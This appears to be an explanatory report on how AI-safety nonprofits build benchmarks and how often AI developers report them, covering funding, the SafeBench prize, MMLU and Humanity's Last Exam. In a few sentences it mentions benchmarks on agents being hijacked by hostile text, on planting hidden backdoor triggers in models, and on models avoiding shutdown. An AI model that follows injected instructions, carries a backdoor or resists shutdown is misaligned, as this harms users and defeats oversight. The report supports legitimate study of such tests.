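# Benchmarks built by AI-safety nonprofits and their influence on what AI developers measure

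## What benchmarks are, and why AI-safety nonprofits build them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. Universities and developers (the companies that train and release the models) built many of the best-known benchmarks. Since 2022, a few small nonprofits that worry about catastrophic harm from AI have also built benchmarks. They hope that developers will run their tests, publish the scores and act on them. The nonprofits cannot require developers to do this, so the strategy works only if developers choose to.

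### What a benchmark consists of

The simplest kind of benchmark is a quiz with questions, an answer key, a scoring rule and usually a human baseline, which is the score that people get on the same questions. A typical multiple-choice question might be "Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun? (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Earth, (D) Mars." A model earns one point for picking B and none for any other answer. If it gets 870 of 1,000 questions right, its score is 87 percent. Blind guessing among four options yields about 25 percent, so that is the floor. If astronomy teachers average 92 percent, the model is not quite at their level.

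The more questions the quiz has, the smaller the difference it can detect. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 80 percent, the standard error is 4 points with 100 questions, so a one-point gain could easily be luck. With 4,000 questions, it falls to about 0.6 points. In *Devising ML Metrics*, the Center for AI Safety's 2022 guide to building machine learning (ML) benchmarks, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside therefore recommend using at least a few thousand questions.

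Many newer benchmarks test agents. An agent is a model plus a program that carries out the actions the model selects, for example in a web browser or on a command line. The agent attempts tasks in a software environment instead of answering questions, and a scoring procedure checks the outcome. Cybench, for example, has forty professional-level hacking exercises. Some agent benchmarks give partial credit, since an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and fail at the last one.

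Either way, the score is a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly. For example, nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist make a weapon, so researchers instead give it a quiz on laboratory methods, which anyone can score in an afternoon.

### Where scores appear, and three degrees of adoption

A benchmark score can appear in three kinds of documents that a developer publishes. The release announcement is the blog post or press release that launches a model. Customers and journalists read it, and it has room for a short table of scores. The model report, which developers call a model card or system card, is a longer document on the model's testing and safety. The safety framework is the developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of capability. A threshold is a score or capability level that triggers some action under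 the framework.

These documents give three degrees of adoption:

- A benchmark is *reported* when a developer publishes a score on it in a model report. This commits the developer to very little, because the report has space for dozens of tests.
- A benchmark is *featured* when the score is in the release announcement. The developer has then picked it as one of the few numbers by which it wants the public to judge the model.
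- A benchmark is *binding* when the safety framework makes some action depend on the score, such as tighter security or a delayed release.

Not every test moves through these degrees in order. A test of dangerous knowledge could become binding without appearing in an announcement, since few companies would advertise how well their model understands viruses. How widely developers use a benchmark is a separate matter. A benchmark is a default if several competing developers report it in release after release without being required to.

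Developers have shown some interest in outside tests. In 2023 Anthropic listed sample tests in an appendix to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Open Philanthropy described them that year as tasks that a domain expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours and that tested whether a model could gather resources and avoid shutdown. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* went further and called for outside tests, including tests for the AI Safety Levels that the company's framework uses as thresholds.

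Governments also run benchmarks. According to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the British and American AI safety institutes used Cybench and LAB-Bench, a biology test, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. A government's use of a benchmark counts as adoption by the developer only when the developer publishes the score or acts on it.

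### The builders and their funders

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022. The Center for AI Safety (2025) describes itself in its terms of use as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, which means it has the American tax status for charities. It combines research with advocacy and support for other researchers, and its stated research aim is "to develop foundational benchmarks and methods" (Center for AI Safety, *Research Projects*). With the company Scale AI, it built Humanity's Last Exam, a test of general knowledge, and WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks and other university researchers published MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, in 2020, before the Center existed.

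Four other organisations, all nonprofits, recur in this report. SecureBio works on biosecurity and helped build the Virology Capabilities Test. FutureHouse, a laboratory that develops AI for biology, made LAB-Bench. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, financed the laboratory's launch. METR measures what AI agents can do on their own. It started as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and built RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems that range from PhD level to open research questions.

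Much of the money for this work comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, enough for about one more year of operations. It also paid for LAB-Bench and Cybench. In 2023 it invited proposals for agent benchmarks and named METR's tasks among its examples. It disclosed then that Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, is married to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center.

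Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a funding profile based on tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to the Center for 2023 and 2024 but omits the exit grant. About 70 percent of the listed total came from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends. The nonprofit of OpenAI, a developer whose models the Center tests, gave $333,333 in 2024 for "Research to ensure AI Safety", which was under 3 percent of the listed total.

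Coefficient Giving, the main funder, has its own tie to the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that its next wave of money, which Stan puts at $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings. Nonprofit status is therefore weak evidence of financial distance from the companies under test, though none of this proves that anyone has softened a test.

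### The argument for building tests

Hendrycks and Woodside write that "metrics drive the ML field" and conclude that people who want to influence the field have to "define the metrics that correlate with progress on the problems we care about". This argument has three steps, and each rests on an assumption that could be false.

Researchers improve what they can measure. With a benchmark score, they can see at once which method did better, even when the methods are very different, and detect small gains that others can build on. This assumes that the score rises only when the real problem shrinks. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that it may not, since researchers can exploit peculiarities of the test, and that the problem may remain after a benchmark is solved. They recommend varied questions, good peer review and, eventually, a new benchmark. The difficulty is greater for safety than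 for, say, image recognition, because the harm in question is often rare or has never happened. Yet building and using safety benchmarks has been the most common response to the risks of AI, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026).

The second step is that researchers will adopt a good measure if it is easy to adopt. Most of the guide is practical advice on making adoption easy. Builders should report a single average, even when the subject has many parts, because people do not remember eight numbers. They should use a metric that the field already knows, supply clean software, and avoid human graders, who are slow and expensive. They should also make the test hard, since researchers who see scores of 90 percent will assume that little remains to be done. A single weakness can make a benchmark fail, because the success factors multiply. If a benchmark needs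 ten things to go right, each with an independent 90 percent chance, all ten will go right only about 35 percent of the time.

This step assumes that a test that is easy to run can still measure what matters, and the advocates themselves disagree about this. In its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy asked for "three Cs". These were construct validity, meaning that a high score should reflect a real ability and a low score its absence; consequential tasks, the hardest of which would take a human expert a few hours or more; and a continuous scale, on which scores rise gradually as models improve. It was willing to give up other conveniences to get these, and even suggested that human experts might rate how close an agent came to success, the kind of grading that Hendrycks and Woodside warn against. By 2025 Coefficient Giving wanted tasks that take world-class experts days. A multiple-choice quiz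 is easier to adopt than a test like that but reveals less about danger, so a nonprofit that wants both wide adoption and a meaningful score will usually have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

The claim that a few people can redirect many follows from these two steps. Hendrycks and Woodside observe that the most used benchmarks are the most likely to gain more users. They also hold that the hard part is the idea, and that producing the data is then "mostly grunt work", so a small team can manage it. Data can also outlast methods. Most techniques for processing language from before 2018 are now irrelevant, while ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009, shaped research for more than a decade. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks proposed that over one third of machine-learning researchers should work on safety problems, far more than the small community that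 already did.

This assumes that the people who follow the benchmark move towards safety. A popular test that rewards general ability may instead speed up AI. The Center for AI Safety tries to avoid this by refusing research that makes models safer only by making them more capable. Open Philanthropy accepted that its agent benchmarks might accelerate dangerous AI and judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. The worry was plausible, since one of its grants, $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software-engineering benchmark, went to a project under Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated goal is to build intelligent agents.

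The other assumption, that what motivates researchers will also motivate companies, gets less attention, and the guide does not show that it is true. Hendrycks and Woodside were describing a research community, in which academics need publications and reviewers expect results on familiar tests. A company answers to customers and investors and can leave out any score it dislikes. Even among researchers, if users choose benchmarks that are already popular, most new ones will attract almost nobody, and Hendrycks and Woodside advise builders to "temper your expectations".

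### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety has also paid other people to build tests. Its first attempt, *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, offered between $100,000 and $500,000 in total and required only a written idea, not data or code. The money came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic offshoot of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022.

Entrants to SafeBench, the successor competition, had to submit working benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety opened it in March 2024 and took entries until February 2025. Schmidt Sciences, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, provided $250,000. Entrants had to publish their code and data, except that the Center would decide case by case for benchmarks on dangerous capabilities. Every benchmark also had to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities".

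Nearly one hundred entries arrived, as the Center reported in its newsletter issue Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. The judges looked at how clearly each entry assessed safety, how much good progress on it would do, and how easily others could run it. Three entries won $50,000 each:

- Cybench, the set of hacking exercises
- AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and over 600 security cases, and tests whether hostile text in an agent's data can hijack the agent
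- BackdoorLLM, which compares ways of planting hidden triggers in a model

Five more benchmarks won $20,000 each. They included BioLP-bench, which tests whether AI systems can find errors in biological lab protocols, and CVE-Bench, which tests whether they can exploit forty critical flaws in real web software.

The results show how hard it is to separate safety from capabilities. AgentDojo measures a defence, so a developer who improves on it has a safer product. Cybench, CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench measure abilities that could do harm, and the direct way to score higher on them is to build a more capable model. Cybench also has the best evidence of influence among the winners, since government institutes and Anthropic had used it on frontier models. They did so before the prize, so the prize cannot have caused that use.

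### Benchmarks as a warning system

A second argument, in which nobody is supposed to raise the score, better explains a test like Cybench. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for proposals began with a disagreement among experts, some of whom expected agents to outperform professionals at nearly all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks could not resolve the disagreement because most of them posed self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which high scores would make sceptics more open to the danger and low scores would reassure worried experts for the time being. It had granted $25 million by July 2024.

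Coefficient Giving's next funding call, in early 2025, tied benchmarks to "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises to take a specific action, such as pausing training, if its model reaches a certain capability. Sixteen companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. If-then commitments depend on the tests that trigger them, and Coefficient Giving considered the existing tests inadequate. Models were already at or above human level in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that the institutes had tested. Most tests could at best rule out a danger, and very few could give strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. The call offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for harder tests, research on how to interpret scores, and better access for outside testers.

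A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, the short version of the call, objected that developers' safety frameworks were "safety-washing" and that better tests would only support them. The staff member who had posted the call replied, "I don't see the labs as the main audience for evaluation results," and added that voluntary frameworks should not govern release decisions in the long run. On that view, a benchmark could succeed even if no developer featured it, provided governments used the scores and had the power to act on them.

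## How a test built outside a company becomes one that companies report

A nonprofit that finishes a benchmark usually posts a paper, a dataset and some code. Several things then have to happen in turn for the test to become a default. Developers' staff must be able to run it cheaply and score it without hiring graders, and the scores must have room to rise. A developer has to publish a score, and a rival has to respond with its own. Then the test has to be included in the software and public rankings used across the industry, until leaving out the score makes a company look worse. The evidence is good for some of these steps and weak for others.

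### Free data, free code and automatic grading

In the 1980s DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for an efficient standard test of speech-to-text systems. Until then, researchers had evaluated their systems only occasionally. The test gave them a score quickly, so they could make a change, see whether the score rose and try again. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues recount this history in *More than Marketing?* (2024) and credit DARPA's test and similar work at IBM with making the field easier to enter and helping it grow.

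Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, that companies see benchmarks as fairly cheap and quick, and may run them regularly while developing a model. A test that needs a virologist to mark every answer is not suited to such regular use.

Free data and code save the developer most of the remaining work. One institution pays to write and check the questions, and everyone else can use them for free. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes strong norms in machine learning favouring open datasets, public competitions and software that lets a researcher run a benchmark with minimal effort.

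It is less clear how complete the package has to be. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four of which came with scripts for reproducing the results. A benchmark can evidently become a leading one without such scripts. But developers don't need them to run a test, so this does not show that free code is unimportant.

Publishing a test's questions and answers online also has a drawback, because a model may memorise them in training. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but solved none added later. Builders who want a test to last therefore have a reason to keep some questions secret, but this makes the test harder for outsiders to run.

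### Room for scores to rise

Hendrycks and Woodside advise builders to make their tests hard, though a developer gains nothing from a test on which every model scores zero. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them, and likewise concluded that a benchmark must be hard enough not to saturate quickly. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

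Companies' choices of benchmarks fit this advice. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), the fullest record of these choices, counts 231 benchmarks in eleven developers' announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of those benchmarks, 71.9 percent had come out within the previous three years and 28.1 percent were new in 2025, so a good new test can evidently reach an announcement within months.

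Developers of closed models, whose inner workings they keep private, seem especially quick to drop easy tests. In the study's popularity ranking, MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, came tenth overall but only 35th among closed models. Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test from 2025, came ninth overall and sixth among closed models. Saturation thus helps an outside builder get a first test adopted, because developers drop older tests, but it later makes the builder's test obsolete too.

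### A rival's answer

If one company announces a score of 40 percent on an unfamiliar test, customers cannot tell whether that is good until a competitor publishes its own score. But the competitor has no obligation to do so, and it may well suspect that the first company chose the test because its model did well on it.

Most of the 231 benchmarks (146, or 63.2 percent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5 percent) appeared in only one release. Baack and colleagues also give the shares for two, three, four and five developers.

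| Developers featuring the benchmark | Number of benchmarks | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 231 | – |
| At least 2 | 85 | 37% |
| At least 3 | 55 | 65% |
| At least 4 | 32 | 58% |
| At least 5 | 21 | 66% |
| At least 6 | 17 | 81% |

Only 37 percent of the tests that one developer featured were also featured by a second. After that, well over half of the tests that reached each number of developers were featured by at least one more. This is what one would expect if a second developer featuring a test makes others more likely to do the same.

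There are other explanations, though. Better tests would spread further even if companies ignored one another. Developers had wholly or partly built 36 of the 231 benchmarks and used them on their own models, and competitors have little reason to advertise a rival's test, so some of the 146 had little chance of spreading. The newest tests had also been out for only a few months, which left little time for a second company to adopt them. A count for a single year cannot separate these causes, but a study that followed each test from one announcement to the next could.

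### Shared software and public rankings

Engineers usually run many benchmarks together, using a program, often called an evaluation harness, that gives a model the questions from each test and collects the scores. HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect are widely used examples. To add a test to a harness, somebody has to download the data, write the prompts and check the scoring. After that, one more score takes an engineer a few minutes and some computing time.

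An outside body can also run the tests itself and publish the results in a public ranking, or leaderboard. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, for instance, combined six benchmarks into one ranking. A test included in such a ranking gets scores for many models, including models whose developers never asked for them.

Outside scores should put pressure on developers, but they are patchy. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled more than 100,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party, either the developer or an outsider, had reported a result, so there was no second figure to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. A developer that expects an outsider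 to publish a lower figure has a good reason to publish its own.

Neither study measures how much a place in a harness or leaderboard raises a test's chances with companies. There is better evidence on what happens among academics once a test is familiar. Koch and colleagues examined papers in 133 research areas on Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning research. They asked how evenly researchers in each area spread their work over the available datasets, and measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If researchers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and there are n datasets with average use x̄, then

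G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

G is 0 if all datasets get equal use. The study multiplies it by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples, so that it reaches 1 if a single dataset gets all the use. Suppose an area has four datasets, and researchers use one of them seven times and the others once each. Then G is 0.45 and the corrected figure is 0.60. The median corrected figure across areas in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each area, the study estimated that the figure had risen by about 0.11 since 2015. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use across the whole catalogue.

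Koch and colleagues suspect a "Matthew effect", in which famous datasets gain more users and their makers gain standing because researchers get credit for good results on them, even where a less famous dataset would suit the problem better. They did not test this explanation. They also see healthy reasons for concentration, since a field needs some agreement on a test before it can compare methods. The finding is still discouraging for a small nonprofit, because researchers were already creating plenty of new datasets for their own areas, but most of the use went to other datasets. Koch and colleagues doubt that rewarding people for making more datasets will change this, and they recommend substantial funding for dataset builders at poorer institutions.

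The study has two weaknesses as a guide to company behaviour. It covers research papers up to 2020, whose authors had to satisfy reviewers. Also, in language processing, the area closest to today's chatbots, concentration rose less than elsewhere, and whether it rose or fell depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

### The cost of leaving a score out

Suppose four developers have published scores between 70 and 80 on a test and a fifth has published nothing. Customers may reasonably guess that the fifth scored below 70. If it actually scored 72, it gains by publishing. Once several developers report scores on a test, others therefore have a reason to do the same, even if they think the test is a poor one.

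Universities have faced this kind of pressure for decades. In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) used rankings of American law schools to argue that public measures change the institutions they measure through "reactivity", which means that people behave differently because someone is measuring them. In *Rating the Rankings* (2009), the same two sociologists described how schools react to the annual lists in *U.S. News & World Report*. Some hand out champagne and bonuses, while others hold emergency meetings and their staff fear for their jobs. Most educators criticise the methods and resent the rankings' influence, but they cannot ignore the rankings because a change in rank affects applications and the opinions of alumni.

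University rankings are only partly comparable to AI benchmarks. The magazine chooses what to count, so a school cannot replace a measure it does badly on with a flattering one, whereas an AI developer can choose which scores to include in its own announcement. A public leaderboard is therefore more like a university ranking than a table of scores in a company's blog post is.

The interviews by Hardy and colleagues suggest that some of the same pressure exists. They started from a theory that people take up new technology when they expect it to be useful, expect it to be easy to use, believe that others who matter to them want them to use it, and have the organisation and equipment to support it. Benchmarks met most of these conditions but fell short on usefulness. People who built products or worked on policy often found the scores inadequate for real decisions, and some wrote their own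 internal tests. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. The sample was small, and everyone in it worked in the United States.

In 2025, however, even the most frequently reported test, AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8 percent of the releases that Baack and colleagues analysed. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5 percent and the fifteenth in 16 percent. These figures overstate how often developers left out a relevant score, because some of the releases were image or audio models, for which a mathematics exam would be pointless. Even so, the number of omissions suggests that companies could skip a well-known test without much harm.

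### Which tests developers featured in 2025

Counting announcements alone would favour the tests of companies that release many models. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked benchmarks by the geometric mean of two numbers:

popularity = √(developers × highlights).

A highlight is one release that features the benchmark. A test with 16 highlights from four developers scores √(4 × 16), or 8, while a test with 40 highlights from one developer scores √(1 × 40), or about 6.3. The first test ranks higher with fewer than half the highlights because more companies featured it.

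The formula reduces the advantage of companies with many releases but does not remove it. The study covered only eleven developers but more than a hundred releases, so the number of highlights can far exceed the number of developers. A test that one company highlighted 40 times would still outrank one that four companies highlighted nine times in total, which scores 6. A high rank therefore does not prove that a test is a default, and the number of developers is worth checking separately.

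AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench ranked highest. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and its organisers did not design it to test AI. It still works as an AI benchmark because its answers are whole numbers that a computer can check and new problems appear every year. Ten of the top fifteen benchmarks tested mathematics at least in part.

The ranking also depends on which releases one counts. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web, came first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, came first for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and fourteenth for closed ones.

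The builder of a popular benchmark does not control how companies present its scores. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that featured it presented it that way. Some filed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from coding to "cost-efficient intelligence". GPQA is more relevant to people who build tests for the sake of safety, because it was designed to provide hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they cannot check themselves. Companies used the questions to advertise how much their models know.

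Baack and colleagues found no benchmark among the 231 that addressed bias, potential harms or safety problems. For example, none measured resistance to prompt injection, the kind of hijacking that AgentDojo tests for.

### Who writes the tests

The study also found that 43.9 percent of benchmark authors worked in industry, 39.0 percent at universities and 10.1 percent at nonprofits. For benchmarks that were new in 2025, industry's share rose to 49.3 percent and the nonprofit share fell to 6.8 percent. Among the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers featured, industry's share was 64.5 percent. More than half of the 36 benchmarks that developers had built for use on their own models also dated from 2025, and OpenAI alone featured ten that it had made. Outside builders therefore compete with a company's own staff for space in its announcements.

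These figures don't quite establish a trend, because all the benchmarks come from announcements in a single year, and the older ones include only those still in use in 2025. If nonprofit tests stayed in use longer than company tests, the older group would have a higher nonprofit share even if the share of new benchmarks built by nonprofits had never changed.

The nonprofit share is also a poor measure of AI-safety groups. Much of it comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that trains its own models and is one of the eleven developers in the study. Its researchers often hold university posts as well, which is the main reason the most common double affiliation among the authors was a university plus a nonprofit. The institute's general language-model research is little evidence about organisations that build tests because they fear catastrophe. The nonprofit share also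 leaves out relevant work, since MMLU is counted under universities despite Hendrycks's later move into the nonprofit world. And because the study counts authors, a test with fifty authors counts as much as ten tests with five each.

### How rarely a test becomes a default

The study's largest gap is that it covers announcements but not model reports. It shows which benchmarks companies *featured*, but not which ones they merely *reported* or made *binding*. The absence of safety tests is therefore expected, because companies usually put those results in the model report.

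Other limits matter less here. The data cover one year and eleven developers, chosen partly for their models' strong performance, so habits at smaller companies may differ. One author sorted the benchmarks into categories, although the other two reviewed the choices. The paper discloses that one of the three had worked for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is among the eleven developers.

Within those limits, few benchmarks become widely reported. At most 17 of the 231 benchmarks, about 7 percent, appeared in the announcements of six or more of the eleven developers. This is a generous count of the benchmarks that developers report routinely, since a single mention by a developer was enough to count. At least one company had also already featured each of the 231, which probably never happens for most new benchmarks. Of the fifteen most popular, only Humanity's Last Exam came even partly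 from an AI-safety nonprofit.

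## MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam: two tests of general knowledge

Five of the fifteen benchmarks that developers featured most in 2025 trace back to Dan Hendrycks. He led the work on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, while he was at a university. Other researchers later extended MMLU into MMLU-Pro and MMMLU, and the fifth benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam. Companies plainly wanted these tests, which makes them a favorable case for judging the strategy of building benchmarks. But they measure models' knowledge and reasoning, and a company can do well on all five without making anything safer.

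### MMLU's questions and first scores

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because older tests had become too easy for models. They had overtaken people on GLUE, a 2018 language test, within a year, and had roughly matched them on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about a year after its release. But the models still understood language much less well than people did. They had also trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, and existing tests measured little of what they had learned about specialised subjects. Hendrycks, Andy Zou, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt worked at the University of California, Berkeley; Collin Burns at Columbia; Steven Basart at the University of Chicago; and Mantas Mazeika at the University of Illinois.

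MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the American medical licensing exam. In one question, a patient has low calcium after thyroid surgery, and the model must work out which blood vessel the surgeon damaged.

Scoring MMLU needs no human judgement. The researchers gave a model up to five solved examples from a subject and then a new question with four options. They took whichever letter the model rated most probable, out of A, B, C and D, as its answer. They kept 14,079 questions for the final score, so an overall score of 44 percent has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Scores for single subjects are less reliable because some subjects have only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 5 points.

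| Who answered | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25.0 |
| Three smaller versions of GPT-3 | 24.9 to 26.0 |
| Crowd workers without special training | 34.5 |
| GPT-3, largest version | 43.9 |
| UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other question sets | 48.9 |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8 |

GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading model at the time. Its scores ranged from 69 percent on American foreign policy to 26 percent on college chemistry.

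The figure for experts is an estimate. Where Hendrycks and colleagues had records from real exams, they used the 95th-percentile score, which was about 87 percent for the medical licensing exam. For the other subjects, they made an educated guess.

The MMLU paper makes a modest argument about safety. GPT-3 and UnifiedQA did especially badly on questions about law and morality, which the paper describes as worrying because future models would need to know what is legal and what is ethical. GPT-3's average confidence in a subject could also differ from its actual accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. But the overall average became the widely cited figure, and it can rise while both problems remain.

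### From a research paper to launch tables

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 86.4 percent on MMLU. That December, Google reported 90.0 percent for Gemini Ultra and said it was the first model to outperform human experts on the test. The margin was 0.2 points, and the experts' score was partly a guess. OpenAI had given GPT-4 five solved examples per question, whereas Google had let Gemini Ultra write out 32 chains of reasoning and combined the results. With five examples and a single answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent, below GPT-4.

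By then Hendrycks's tests were almost unavoidable for developers of new language models. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), a paper by the French company Mistral on one of its models, cites both MMLU and MATH. At the end of that year, Pillay (2024) described MMLU as perhaps the most popular benchmark in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 88 percent on MMLU, and its o1 had scored 92.3 percent.

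MMLU has most of the features that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend in their guide for builders: a single average, automatic scoring and plenty of room for scores to rise. Its success is limited evidence for their advice, because Hendrycks co-wrote the guide two years after MMLU came out and may have been describing what had worked. MMLU also came out at a good time. The three smaller GPT-3 models scored no better than chance, and only the largest could apply knowledge from its training text. A year or two earlier, every GPT model would have scored about 25 percent, so developers could not have used MMLU to compare them.

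### MMLU's wrong answers and its successors

Students had copied thousands of MMLU's questions from the internet, and many came with mistakes. Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025). They estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key, two correct options or no correct option. They found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they checked.

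Errors like these limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 6.5 percent of the questions had a wrong answer in the key, a model that always gave the true answer would score 93.5 percent, only about a point more than o1 did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI-safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Pillay that past a certain point "more capable models will not give you significantly higher scores". A model can still score higher by memorising the key's wrong answers, so scores near the top are hard to interpret.

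Two successors, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU, have kept MMLU-style tests in use. For MMLU-Pro, a separate group of researchers raised the number of answer options from four to ten, which lowers the expected score for blind guessing from 25 to 10 percent, and added more college-level problems that need several steps of reasoning. OpenAI released MMMLU, a translation of MMLU's test questions into other languages. In the 2025 popularity ranking by Baack and colleagues, MMLU-Pro came fourth, MMLU tenth and MMMLU joint eleventh with MATH. MMMLU ranked eighth among Western developers but 45th among Chinese ones.

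The original MMLU is now mainly a test for weaker models. Ranked by number of mentions, it came sixth among open-weight models but 35th among closed ones. It came first among fully open-source models, whose makers publish their training data and code as well as the finished model, but only 10 of the 139 releases were of that kind, so first place required very few mentions.

Companies therefore used MMLU for a long time, but its creators had little control over how it was used. Google decided how to compare Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on the test, and other people wrote the versions that companies now prefer.

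### How Humanity's Last Exam gathered its questions

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI set out to replace tests like MMLU with one that would take much longer to saturate. They described it as the final academic benchmark of its kind, with fixed answers across many subjects. As Baack and colleagues note, the two organizations originally planned to call it "Humanity's Last Stand".

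The organisers asked experts for questions and accepted only those that the leading models at the time got wrong. According to Scale AI, contributors tried out more than 70,000 questions. Human experts then reviewed about 13,000, and 3,000 were included in the first public version, released in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them researchers or professors. Some questions include images. In one published example, the contributor describes a small bone near a hummingbird's tail and asks how many pairs of tendons it supports.

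The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, a total of $500,000, or about $167 for each question in the first version. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper. The organisers also had to pay for staff and for running every trial question through several models. The prize money was less than a tenth of the Center's first grant from Open Philanthropy.

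When Humanity's Last Exam launched, every model scored below 10 percent, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The organisers had thrown out the questions that models could answer, so low scores were almost guaranteed and are weak evidence of AI's limits. Summer Yue, Scale AI's director of research, acknowledged that even the few correct answers might have been due to chance. The speed at which scores rose afterwards is more informative. Hendrycks expected that they might rise quickly. When he released MATH in 2021, the best model scored below 10 percent, and models passed 90 percent three years later.

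The mix of subjects is narrower than the name suggests. Mathematics makes up 41 percent of the questions, and the humanities and social sciences combined make up 9 percent. Baack and colleagues also object to the builders' claim that the exam measures reasoning because its answers can't be found by searching online. A fact can be hard to find because few people have written about it, and a model can know it without reasoning. The hummingbird question is open to this objection.

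### The audit of its chemistry and biology answers

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 5 percent of the 70,000 trial questions had a wrong key, and that no model ever gave the wrong answer listed in the key. All 3,500 of these questions would have passed the filter and made up 27 percent of the 13,000 that went to the reviewers. The reviewers would then have had to catch the errors to keep them out of the test.

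The reviewers were not well placed to do that, because the organisers had told them they did not have to check the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes. To find the remaining errors, the organisers offered a reward to anyone who reported a serious one by 21 March 2025. People had to report errors privately, and Scale AI warned that anyone who posted a question or an error in public would lose the reward. The organisers then removed faulty and easily searchable questions and settled on a final set of 2,500.

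In July 2025 FutureHouse, the laboratory that made LAB-Bench, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own AI system to compare the answers with the scientific literature and had human experts check a sample of the results. Baack and colleagues report that the audit found peer-reviewed work directly contradicting 29 percent of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, and chemists expect it to be neither a gas nor especially unreactive.

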